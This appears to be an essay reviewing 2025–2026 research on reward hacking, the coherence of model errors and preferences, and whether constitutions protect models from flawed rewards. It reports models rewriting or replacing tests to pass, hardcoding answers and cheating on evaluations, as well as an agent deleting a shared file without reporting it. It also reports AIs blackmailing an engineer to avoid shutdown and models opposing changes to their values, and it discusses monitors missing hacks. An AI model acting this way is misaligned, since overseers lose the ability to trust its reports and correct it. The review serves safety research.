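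Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Countdown-Code*, that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking. They compare two programs by the same model, of which only the first exploits the tests. It was supposed to compute a sum from a list of numbers, but it returned 6 for the list in one visible test, 14 for the list in the other, and 0 for everything else. The second program calculated how long a character in a game stays poisoned after several attacks. Its method was general but gave wrong answers when attacks overlapped, and it passed the visible tests because they happened to include no overlaps.

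Hidden tests can't distinguish these cases, so Khalifa and colleagues also had a language model read the code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used much shorter programming problems than SpecBench and found that a language model was very good at spotting unambiguous hacking and that hidden tests added very little.

For the question of scale, the agent's intent matters less than whether working towards the visible tests made the program worse or the agent would have failed anyway. A direct check would be to have the same agent build the same program from the specification alone, then compare the two programs' scores on the hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues do not report this comparison, but they ran a related experiment in which they added tests of combined features to the visible set and left the hidden tests unchanged.

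On the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, though the task has only 11 hidden tests, so the improvement amounts to about three of them. The agent evidently could make the features work together but had lacked a reason to. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points, apparently because the agent struggled to satisfy more tests that made conflicting demands on closely linked code. On several other tasks, the gap hardly changed, which suggests that those combinations of features were hard to build. The gap therefore reflects both gaming and inability, in proportions that vary from task to task.

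This is also the only SpecBench experiment that varies how the objective is built. Better coverage helped where poor coverage was the problem, as one would expect from the theorem on incomplete proxies. The result does not support a general claim that more tests make an objective either safer or more dangerous.

Human supervision does not solve the problem of incomplete test coverage. Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under continuous human guidance, with a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs as the target. On SpecBench's compiler task, this compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points, compared with a median gap of 55 points for the autonomous agents using AIDE. In nearly all its failures, the compiler accepted invalid programs that it should have rejected. The suite that guided its development contained only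 valid programs.

### Training against tests a model can rewrite

SpecBench searches with models that are already trained, whereas Khalifa and colleagues trained models against a flawed test, in a setting where they could calculate the true reward exactly. The task comes from the game Countdown, in which players combine a set of numbers to reach a target. The model receives two files, one for its answer and one containing the test, and may edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true reward is 1 only if the answer solves the original puzzle. A response counts as a hack if it earns the proxy reward but not the true one.

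In one puzzle, the numbers were 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target was 57, which can be reached with 83 − 96/6 − 10. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model found an expression equal to 175 and changed the target to 175. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote that it could find no solution and replaced the test with one that always passes.

Reinforcement learning alone led two of eight models to hack. The other six got better at the puzzle, although they could have used the same loophole. The result changed when Khalifa and colleagues first trained the models to imitate 15,599 answers by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They had kept every answer that passed the test, including about 1.2% that were hacks. The models still almost never hacked after this imitation stage. Reinforcement learning then raised the hacking rate to 96% in Qwen2.5-7B, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero under the same procedure.

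When the team removed the hacks from the imitation data, Qwen2.5-7B almost never hacked during the same reinforcement learning and solved about 78% of the puzzles, even though the reward was just as flawed. This fits Gao and colleagues' hypothesis that reinforcement learning mostly reweights responses the policy could already write. Reweighting is not the full explanation, though, since two models found the loophole without any demonstrations.

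The experiment does not clearly show how model size affects hacking. After the imitation stage, the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters generally hacked more than the smaller ones. But before that stage, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned to hack and the 7-billion-parameter version did not. The team also trained the two groups differently, updating all the parameters of the smaller models but only a small added set in the larger ones.

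The smaller models' resistance to hacking also depended on the data, and the proportion of hacks apparently mattered more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B hacked less than 20% of the time after training on the original mixture, which contained nearly 190 hacks, but about 80% of the time after training on 2,000 examples that included only 100 hacks.

The models learned more than the original trick. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Qwen2.5-7B's hacking rate among solutions that passed the visible tests rose from 3% before this training to 38% after it. The model mostly wrote the expected answers into its code instead of overwriting the test. Deducting reward for hacking during training lowered this rate to as little as 15%. Instructions not to tamper with the test also suppressed hacking, but the stricter wording reduced the true reward to zero.

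### How often current models cheat

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The published rate is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

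| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so small differences in this table mean little. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance.

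It can't be attributed to size, though, because developers seldom publish the size of their leading models, and the models also differ in training data, in the tasks used for reinforcement learning, and in how hard the developer tried to train cheating out. The two Claude Opus models are ten points apart, and we can't tell from the scores whether size, training or something else caused the difference. Results can differ widely even between models of similar size. In Countdown-Code, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters went through the same training and ended up at 96% and near zero.

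*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports no consistent relationship between how capable models are and how much they cheat. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, models search a simulated system for a hidden string of characters, under rules about what they may attack. Every model examined tried to cheat at least some of the time, for example by looking up solutions online or probing the evaluation software. AISI concludes that the details of training, including alignment training, substantially affect cheating.

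*ImpossibleBench* (2025) shows the opposite trend from SpecBench. It gives models programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that they can pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5, the best performer, cheated on 54% of one set of tasks. The two trends are compatible because a more capable model is more likely to find an honest solution when one exists, but on tasks without one, its extra ability can only help it cheat.

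These impossible tasks are also a small test of an inconsistent objective, because no program can satisfy both the instructions and the tests. The argument about fragmented systems predicts that the outcome will follow whichever part is easier to satisfy. GPT-5 followed the tests rather than the instructions about half the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did so less often than the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7. A finished model can therefore resolve the conflict either way, and greater capability does not determine which way.

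An agent's setting can affect whether it cheats as much as its model does. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on more than 20,000 agents built from six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A model that rarely cheats when it works alone may therefore cheat much more often in a group.

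The rate of hacking also varies with the kind of task. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and the rate ranged from 16.3% on one type of task to 82.5% on another. It fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000, so hacking can become less common as a task gets larger in one respect.

A proper test of the effect of size would train models that differ only in size against the same flawed tests and compare them at equal optimisation pressure. The closest comparison among commercial models is between GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, in an online post titled *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*. After training on examples of reward hacking that did little harm, models also hacked more on tasks where hacking did serious harm, and the effect was stronger in GPT-4.1. However, the post counts only successful hacks, so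 the larger model may have been better at hacking without being more inclined to hack.

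## Whether larger models behave more or less consistently

The experiments so far varied the objective, but a model can also be inconsistent in its own behaviour. It may solve a problem on one run and fail on the next, or state preferences that contradict each other. Two studies appear to disagree about whether this gets worse with scale. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) found that language models fail more erratically the longer they reason, and that larger models are sometimes more erratic too. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) found that more capable models state more coherent preferences.

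### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues ran the same model on the same task many times and split its error into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which differs between runs. Statisticians normally measure bias and variance by retraining a model several times. Here the model stayed fixed, and the randomness came from sampling its answers and, on multiple-choice questions, from changing the worked examples in the prompt.

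The arithmetic is simplest for programming tasks, where unit tests mark the result. If a program fails a given test in a share f of the runs, that test contributes

error = f, bias² = f², variance = f(1 − f)

and the last two add up to the first. The team averaged these over all the tests and divided the total variance by the total error. They call the result error-incoherence. It is 0 if every mistake repeats exactly, and it approaches 1 if almost none do.

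Suppose two models each write a program that has to pass ten tests.

| | Failures | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | One test, in 90% of runs | 0.09 | 0.081 | 0.009 | 10% |
| Model B | Nine tests, each in 10% of runs | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.081 | 90% |

Both models fail 0.9 tests per run on average. Model A usually fails the same test, so running it again will rarely help, whereas Model B fails different tests from run to run, so another attempt will usually fix any particular failure.

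Error-incoherence does not measure how often a model fails. A model that failed each of the ten tests in 1% of runs would be far better than either of these models, but its error-incoherence would be 99%. A model that failed every test on every run would score 0%.

### Longer reasoning and more erratic failures

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept being disconnected. The team collected at least 30 answers to each question and grouped the questions by the model's average reasoning length. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length, or with the number of actions on the software tasks, for every model.

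Models reason longer on harder questions and get more of them wrong, so difficulty could explain some of this. It does not fully explain the results on the software tasks. By the formula above, each test's variance share is 1 − f, so failing the same tests more often would lower error-incoherence. But error and error-incoherence rose together as the number of actions grew, so the extra failures must have been spread over more tests.

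To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although both halves were about equally accurate. This doesn't show that long reasoning makes a model erratic. For some questions, short arguments may make only one answer plausible, while long arguments can make several plausible. A model may also reason for longer because it is already wavering between answers. When the team raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, which is hard to reconcile with a simple causal explanation.

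Averaging several attempts reduces variance but not bias. In a test with o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, up to 32. Averaging nine attempts by each model in the table would reduce model B's error from 0.09 to 0.018, but model A's only to 0.082. Agents acting in the world can seldom do this, since they can't undo an action and try again.

### The effect of model size

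The fullest evidence on model size comes from tests of Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on 5,700 questions from the MMLU exam. The researchers grouped the questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest model reasoned about them. As the models grew, error-incoherence fell on the easiest questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the researchers call this last trend noisy. Size mattered less than reasoning length. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of all sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence at a given reasoning length.

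The larger models were still more accurate on the hardest questions. On those questions, bias fell with model size about as quickly as it did on easy questions, but variance fell much more slowly. For example, if a small model has a bias² of 0.10 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.04 and 0.06, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 60% even though total error halves and both of its parts shrink.

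Hägele and colleagues found a clearer trend in a synthetic task. They trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves downhill to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables. Each model then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Bias was the distance from the bottom of the bowl to the average finishing point, and variance was the scatter of the finishing points. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. They conclude that the models learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. However, the models always chose their most likely output, so the scatter came from the different starting points. This differs from the variance seen when a language model changes its answer to the same question.

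The idea behind these experiments comes from *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), in which Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, proposed that more intelligent agents behave less coherently. Many fears about advanced AI assume that a very intelligent system would relentlessly pursue a single goal, but people are intelligent and often undermine their own plans. To test this, Sohl-Dickstein had four people list 60 entities, including AI models, animals, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence generally ranked lower for coherence.

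Eleven people's impressions are weak evidence, and the raters disagreed much more about coherence than about intelligence. One reader objected that this notion of coherence favours simple machines. A thermostat seems to pursue a goal single-mindedly, but only in the narrow setting it was built for. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* calls Sohl-Dickstein's arguments reasonable but too weak to support the conclusions.

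### Criticism and the authors' reply

The 2026 paper drew sharper criticism, above all for its use of the word "incoherent". The online essay *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* describes a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. By the paper's measure, its errors are almost entirely incoherent, but the model could still competently pursue goals its users would reject. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

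The essay also criticises the paper for selective emphasis. The abstract highlighted the settings in which larger models were more incoherent, but in most experiments incoherence stayed the same or fell with size. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, it fell in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. In the synthetic task, the small models missed the function's minimum because they lacked skill. A highly capable system with the wrong goal would be a different problem, and the essay finds almost no evidence about it in these results.

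The reasons for expecting erratic behaviour are also disputed. Hägele and colleagues offer two, though they did not test a mechanism. The first is that small errors accumulate over a long run unless something corrects them. The second is that very few of the ways a complex system could behave amount to optimising a fixed goal, so it is hard to train a system to do so. The first reason is plausible, but the second does not show that such training is hard. As the essay points out, very few possible behaviours amount to writing grammatical English, yet training produces that without trouble.

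One of the paper's co-authors replied that they agreed with some of the criticism. They said that "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured. They also conceded that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. Hägele and colleagues then revised their blog post, which now uses "error incoherence" throughout and describes its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. They still suggest that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for, but they now call their results only "a piece of evidence" for this.

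The essay says the paper excludes, by assumption, deceptive models, which behave well under observation while pursuing some other aim. The authors do not concede this and answer that deception would appear as bias, because the model would consistently bring about an outcome its designers did not want. That is true in principle, but the measurement covers only the tasks in the test, so a model that behaved well throughout testing would add nothing to the measured bias.

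Hägele and colleagues acknowledge the limitation of their study that matters most for a flawed reward. Bias can arise because the model falls short of its training objective, or because the objective differs from what the designers intended. They believe the second source was not meaningfully present in their tasks, since a correct answer to a science question is what the designers want. Where the objective is badly specified, they worry that this second source would come to dominate as more capable models eliminate the other errors. Several failures in earlier experiments fit that description, including that of the model Li and colleagues rewarded for correctness and brevity, which settled into giving bare guesses.

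### Stated preferences that become more coherent

Mazeika and colleagues studied preferences instead of mistakes. They described 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them, answering only "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

They then looked for a set of utilities, or numerical values, that would explain the choices. In their model, the utility of each outcome x varies around an average μ_x with variance σ_x², and the probability of choosing x over y is

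Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. The closer these predictions come to choices left out of the fitting, the more coherent the preferences.

The predictions became more accurate and contradictions became rarer as models became more capable. A model contradicts itself if it prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing by coin toss would produce such a cycle in 25% of groups of three, while the largest models produced one in less than 1%. When the team asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire at a particular museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, so the utilities only partly predict what a model will say in free text. Many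 of these comparisons rank models by their MMLU scores, so they are evidence about capability more than about the number of parameters.

Some of the preferences were troubling. The utilities fitted to GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their own values. To measure this, Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preferences had reversed and checked whether it rated larger reversals lower. They say this does not show that current models actively resist such changes. More reassuringly, larger models were generally more averse to gaining power by force.

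### A stricter test of coherence

Fitting utilities to a fixed list of choices may be too easy a test. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether the preferences carry over to new cases. They wrote weaker and stronger versions of outcomes from the earlier study, making a "ladder" of seven statements for each. A ladder might run from a forest that loses most of its species to one that recovers them all. If a model prefers a partly recovered forest to an unrelated outcome, it should also prefer a fully recovered forest to that outcome.

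The team had the models compare every step of 100 ladders with 30 other statements, 20 times each. For each pairing of a ladder with a statement, the team checked whether the model chose each step at least as often as the step below it. On average, this held for only 59.5% of pairings. The models could usually tell which of two steps in the same ladder was better, choosing it in 97.3% of direct comparisons.

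Coherence did not rise steadily with size in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, but it did rise when the models reasoned before answering.

| Model | Sequences passed, no reasoning | Sequences passed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning did not help every model, and GLM-4.5, an open model, dropped from 79.5% to 70.7%. Comparing sizes within a family does not isolate the effect of scale, because developers often train small models to imitate larger ones. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that this imitation may make the smaller model more coherent.

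The pass rate exaggerates how inconsistent the models are. A sequence fails if any of its six comparisons between neighbouring steps shows the model choosing the higher step less often, even by one time in 20. A smooth rising curve still fitted the sequences well, with an average R² of 0.93. The test can also be too lenient, because a model that rejects the ladder's statement at every step produces a flat sequence, which passes. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but whose choices changed little on average from the bottom of the ladders to the top. Capable models may therefore still have broadly ordered preferences, but the results cast doubt on the claim that size alone makes them coherent.

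Pass rates also depended on the subject. Without reasoning, they averaged 68% for statements about life and species and 38% for those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data. If so, some of the incoherence comes from human disagreement.

### How both findings can hold

The two main studies measure different things, so the same behaviour can look quite different in each. Suppose a model picks each of two answers half the time. Mazeika and colleagues would infer that it values the two outcomes equally, which involves no contradiction. If one of the answers were correct, Hägele and colleagues would count half of the model's error as variance. Sonnet 4 behaved much like this on one question about being disconnected, where it switched between the two answers on almost every attempt, although the team chose this example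 for its unusually high variance.

The tasks also differ. Choosing "A" or "B" takes a single step, and larger models were also more consistent on easy questions that needed little reasoning. The erratic failures came mostly from long tasks. An agent could have coherent preferences, ranking honesty above speed every time someone asks, and still act unreliably, such as by losing track of an instruction on the two-hundredth step of a software repair.

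Variance can therefore make up a growing share of error while failures of every kind become fewer, as in the example where total error halved, so a growing share is not a sign of growing misalignment. The remaining failures can still be dangerous. A model that does something harmful on one run in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of getting through 100 tests without doing it, but a widely used system may perform the same task millions of times.

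Erratic failures also fit poorly with the argument about fragmented systems. If the outcome followed whichever part is easiest to satisfy, the same kind of failure should keep recurring. The variance in long tasks looks more like lapses than a consistent shortcut. But these tasks had clear right answers and no flawed reward to exploit, so they don't directly test this prediction.

Greater coherence helps only if a model's aims are good. It makes a model safer if the model avoids coercion, but more dangerous if the model puts its own survival first. According to the essay on value systematization, the danger would arise when a system simplifies a patchwork of values into something more unified. The trend that Mazeika and colleagues report is compatible with that prediction, but answers to forced choices can't show whether models are simplifying their values in this way.

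Neither study varied how developers built the training objective, so neither shows whether a fragmented objective produces an inconsistent model. The closest evidence comes from Ajayi and colleagues, who compared two versions of GLM-4.5. The version trained only to predict text passed 10.1% of the sequences, while the version with further training passed 79.5% without reasoning. This suggests that later training can make preferences much more orderly, but part of the difference may come from the scoring. The team scored the first version on its exact probabilities, where even a tiny dip counts as a failure, and scored the second on its actual choices.

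## Whether giving a model reasons for its rules protects it from a flawed reward

Developers can give a model its rules as a bare list or explain them, for example by deriving them all from one value. If disconnected rules make alignment fragile, a model whose rules share a basis should follow them more reliably when a flawed reward favours breaking one. But it could also do worse, because training that weakens the shared value could weaken every rule at once.

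Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, come closest to testing whether giving a model reasons for its rules protects it from a flawed reward. They trained one model on several versions of a written constitution and then rewarded it for breaking the rules.

### Three constitutions with the same five rules

The model was gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI with 20 billion parameters. Every constitution required it never to game an evaluation, to be honest, to avoid causing serious harm, to favour America, and to prefer six listed cheeses, such as Colby, over six others, such as Stilton. The original model has no preference for America or for these cheeses, so the team could use those two rules to check whether training had worked.

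The bare-rules constitution gives no reasons. The assigned-rules constitution says the rules bind the model because the constitution assigns them, and that "each rule stands on its own". The value-grounded constitution derives the other four rules from loyalty to America. It says gaming an evaluation is wrong because America will lead in AI only if people can trust that its models really did the work, and the listed cheeses are better because buying them supports American producers.

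The team first trained the model on synthetic documents that described the rules in various settings. The model then answered questions with the constitution in its instructions, and the team trained it to give the suitable answers without those instructions. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged consistent with the constitution.

By the end, the models almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company. When the team asked why, the assigned-rules model cited its constitution and the value-grounded model cited American interests, so the different reasons at least showed up in the models' explanations.

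### Training on hackable coding tasks

Khursheed and colleagues then trained the models on programming tasks with loopholes, which they took from *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. In some tasks, the model had to rewrite part of a library without using the original, which was still installed. In others, it solved olympiad problems whose test cases it could see and sometimes edit. Each run lasted 50 steps, with 320 attempts per step.

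To measure hacking, the team used new ImpossibleBench tasks, which a program can pass only by cheating. The tasks came from Impossible-LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and Impossible-SWEbench, a set of repairs to real software. The model was instructed to stop if it found a faulty test. A third test, School of Reward Hacks, has mostly non-coding requests that reveal how a grader will score the answer. In one, the model is asked for a thank-you note and told that the score depends on the number of words like "grateful".

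After reinforcement learning, gpt-oss-20b without constitution training hacked 38% of the Impossible-LiveCodeBench tasks, up from 3%. The constitution-trained models also learned to hack after the same reinforcement learning. Judging from the total number of hacks, they averaged about 29% on these tasks and about 15% on Impossible-SWEbench, where gpt-oss-20b hacked 19%. Constitution training made a larger difference on School of Reward Hacks, which looks least like the coding environments. The constitution-trained models hacked about half as often as gpt-oss-20b on that test.

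The team also added questions about the constitution to every step of training on the coding tasks, and rewarded the model for answers that followed the rules. These answers made up about a quarter of the text the model generated. Hacking did not fall on ImpossibleBench, but on School of Reward Hacks the assigned-rules and value-grounded models hacked 26% and 24% of the time, compared with 37% for both when the team added ordinary chat requests instead.

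Hacking could easily persist under this objective because the two rewards applied to different prompts. The policy could earn both by following the rules in conversation and hacking in code, which is roughly what it learned to do.

Constitution training may also have made some hacking harder to catch. On Impossible-SWEbench, three AI monitors caught a smaller share of the constitution-trained models' hacks than of gpt-oss-20b's. Most of this difference arose because the models hacked different tasks. On the 70 tasks that every model hacked, the monitors caught about the same share of each model's hacks.

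### 52% against 13%

Khursheed and colleagues conclude that the reasons behind the rules make little difference. On Impossible-LiveCodeBench, where the models had tools as in training, the assigned-rules model ended up hacking 52% of tasks, while the value-grounded model, which was given reasons, hacked only 13%. They discount this difference because it was no larger than the differences between repeat runs of the same training.

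Each model had three reinforcement learning runs, but the averages exclude one assigned-rules run in which the model's reasoning was missing on most turns. The 52% is therefore an average of two runs and the 13% an average of three. If the reasons had no effect, the two assigned-rules runs would still have the two highest results of the five by chance one time in ten.

The averages also limit how much the two groups of runs can overlap. The three value-grounded runs averaged 13%, so none of them can have hacked more than about 39% of tasks. If one of the two assigned-rules runs fell within that range, the other must have hacked at least 65%. Such a wide spread is plausible because the same two runs also differed widely on another measure. One still chose the listed cheese on 359 of 360 questions, while the other chose it only 46% of the time.

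Each constitution went through the earlier training stages only once, so repeating the reinforcement learning doesn't capture all the variation. A quirk of that earlier run would affect every later run for the same constitution. In a control experiment with only one run per model, the team trained both models on ordinary bug fixing, without deliberate loopholes. The assigned-rules model then hacked 0.5% of the Impossible-LiveCodeBench tasks and the value-grounded model 6.4%, the reverse of their order after training on hackable tasks.

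These results are consistent with reasons giving substantial protection or none, so it is too confident to conclude that they make "little difference". The evidence that neither constitution prevented hacking is stronger, and this finding also held when the team tested the models without tools.

The team also did not put the bare-rules model through this training, which would have been the most direct comparison. The assigned-rules constitution is a reasonable substitute for a fragmented one, since it presents each rule as independent. But it also requires the model to follow every rule exactly as written, which could have an effect of its own. Loyalty to one country is also an odd foundation for honest programming, so a different value might have worked better.

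### The value faded and the cheese preference mostly survived

Reinforcement learning often weakened the models' preference for America, even when it did not reward breaking the constitution. After ordinary bug-fixing training, the assigned-rules model chose the American option 59.5% of the time and the value-grounded model 77%, although both had almost always chosen it before. The models mostly kept their cheese preference across the different kinds of reinforcement learning.

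In the value-grounded constitution, the cheese preference is supposed to follow from loyalty to America. If the model had learned it that way, weakening the loyalty should have weakened the preference too. A document that derives its rules from one value therefore may not produce a model whose rules depend on that value. The model may learn each rule separately, and the explanation as one more fact. The rules would then be less likely to all fail at once, but this would also remove the main reason to expect a shared value to protect them.

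### Evidence that reasons help

In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Chloe Li and colleagues compared a list of rules with the same list plus an explanation of the values behind the rules. According to Khursheed and colleagues, the explanations made models less likely to reinterpret a rule to justify breaking it. The comparison used fixed tests and did not follow the models through reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking the rules. Both findings could therefore be right, if explanations help a model apply its rules but do little once training rewards breaking those rules.

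Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied Anthropic's Claude models in invented scenarios where an AI could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining such opportunities reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also included explicit reasoning about ethics. The team added instructions, such as a commitment to transparency, to produce those examples, so the answers may have differed in other ways too.

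Another dataset consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations improved the model as much as training on about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. Since the conversations looked much less like the test, this suggests that the model had learned something more general than which action to avoid.

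Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of constitution documents lasted through further reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the constitution also encourages. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not believe their methods would reduce the risk of reward hacking in environments that encourage it. They also have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale.

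### Later training that conflicts with earlier training

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how easily later examples override a motive a model has learned from documents. Their models chose crews for trading voyages. Some had first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, a set of rules for sharing out work regardless of price.

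The team then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 sample decisions. In one version, the crew the charter required was always also the most profitable, so the examples fitted either motive. In another, 164 of the decisions (2%) favoured profit over the charter. The table shows how often the models followed the charter in new cases where it conflicted with profit.

| Model parameters | Tokens of charter documents | No conflicting examples | 2% conflicting | 2% conflicting, no charter documents |
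|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 50 million | 65% | 9% | 8% |
| 27 billion | 190 million | 75% | 5% | 10% |
| About 110 billion | 190 million | 90% | 13% | 5% |

When nothing conflicted with them, the charter documents raised charter-following by 43 percentage points in the 12-billion-parameter model, 32 in the 27-billion one and 53 in the largest, compared with models not trained on them. The effect did not grow steadily with size, and the 164 examples reversed the behaviour at every size. Increasing the documents to a billion tokens left the largest model following the charter only 17% of the time. Just 2% of the examples distinguished between the two motives, but all of these favoured profit, so the conflict was greater than that percentage suggests.

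Contradictory examples also weakened the motive. Most of the benefit of the documents disappeared when a tenth of the examples favoured the charter, a tenth favoured profit and the rest fitted both. Nearly all these results come from one training run per setting.

Describing the charter also helped less than giving worked examples of it. Without charter documents, the 12-billion-parameter model followed the charter 22% of the time. Documents that only discussed the charter raised this to 37%, and documents that included worked cases raised it to 65%. Kutasov and colleagues likewise found that combining principles with demonstrations worked best.

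Asking a model about its rules would not have revealed the change. The largest model knew the charter about as well, and endorsed following rules about as much, with the conflicting examples as without them. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose profit.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to remove the conflict between a model's values and its reward. Models that learn to hack their reward can become misaligned in other ways, perhaps because they associate hacking with bad character. The researchers therefore trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as helpful because it lets developers find and fix loopholes. They then rewarded the model for hacking.

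The model expressed the new belief consistently, even in debate. Yet after it learned to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. A similar explanation did prevent the wider misalignment when the team put it in the prompt during training. An explanation can therefore affect what a model learns from a reward, but a model can repeat the explanation without having learned to generalise from it.

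The effects of earlier training can fade even when no reward opposes them. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment with three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. One trained on stories about AI systems that behave well, one on stories about AI systems that behave badly, and one on neither. After further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, the three copies did not differ significantly on average on agent tasks, which included impossible coding problems. The stories described particular choices and did not teach a constitution, so this result does not contradict the more durable effects found at Anthropic.

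*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that teaching a model beneficial traits through reinforcement learning made it more resistant to later training on bad medical advice. The model still became worse at medicine, but its behaviour in other areas declined much less than that of a model without the earlier training. The paper calls this evidence preliminary. The finding resembles the School of Reward Hacks result, in which constitution training helped most on tasks unlike those that rewarded bad behaviour.

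### When the written rules contradict each other

The evidence on contradictory constitutions comes mainly from finished models. Zhang and colleagues searched OpenAI's specification for conflicts and grouped their test requests by how much five OpenAI models disagreed. The share of requests on which all five failed to meet the specification was 0.7% where they disagreed least and 9.7% where they disagreed most. If the specification were clear, a wider variety of answers should make it more likely that at least one complies, so a failure by all five suggests a problem in the text.

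Each developer's models resolved many conflicts in a characteristic way. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini models emphasised emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency. These patterns look more like stable priorities than a habit of following whichever rule is easiest to satisfy. But the developers train their models differently in many respects, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of contradictory rules.

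### What a test across model sizes would need

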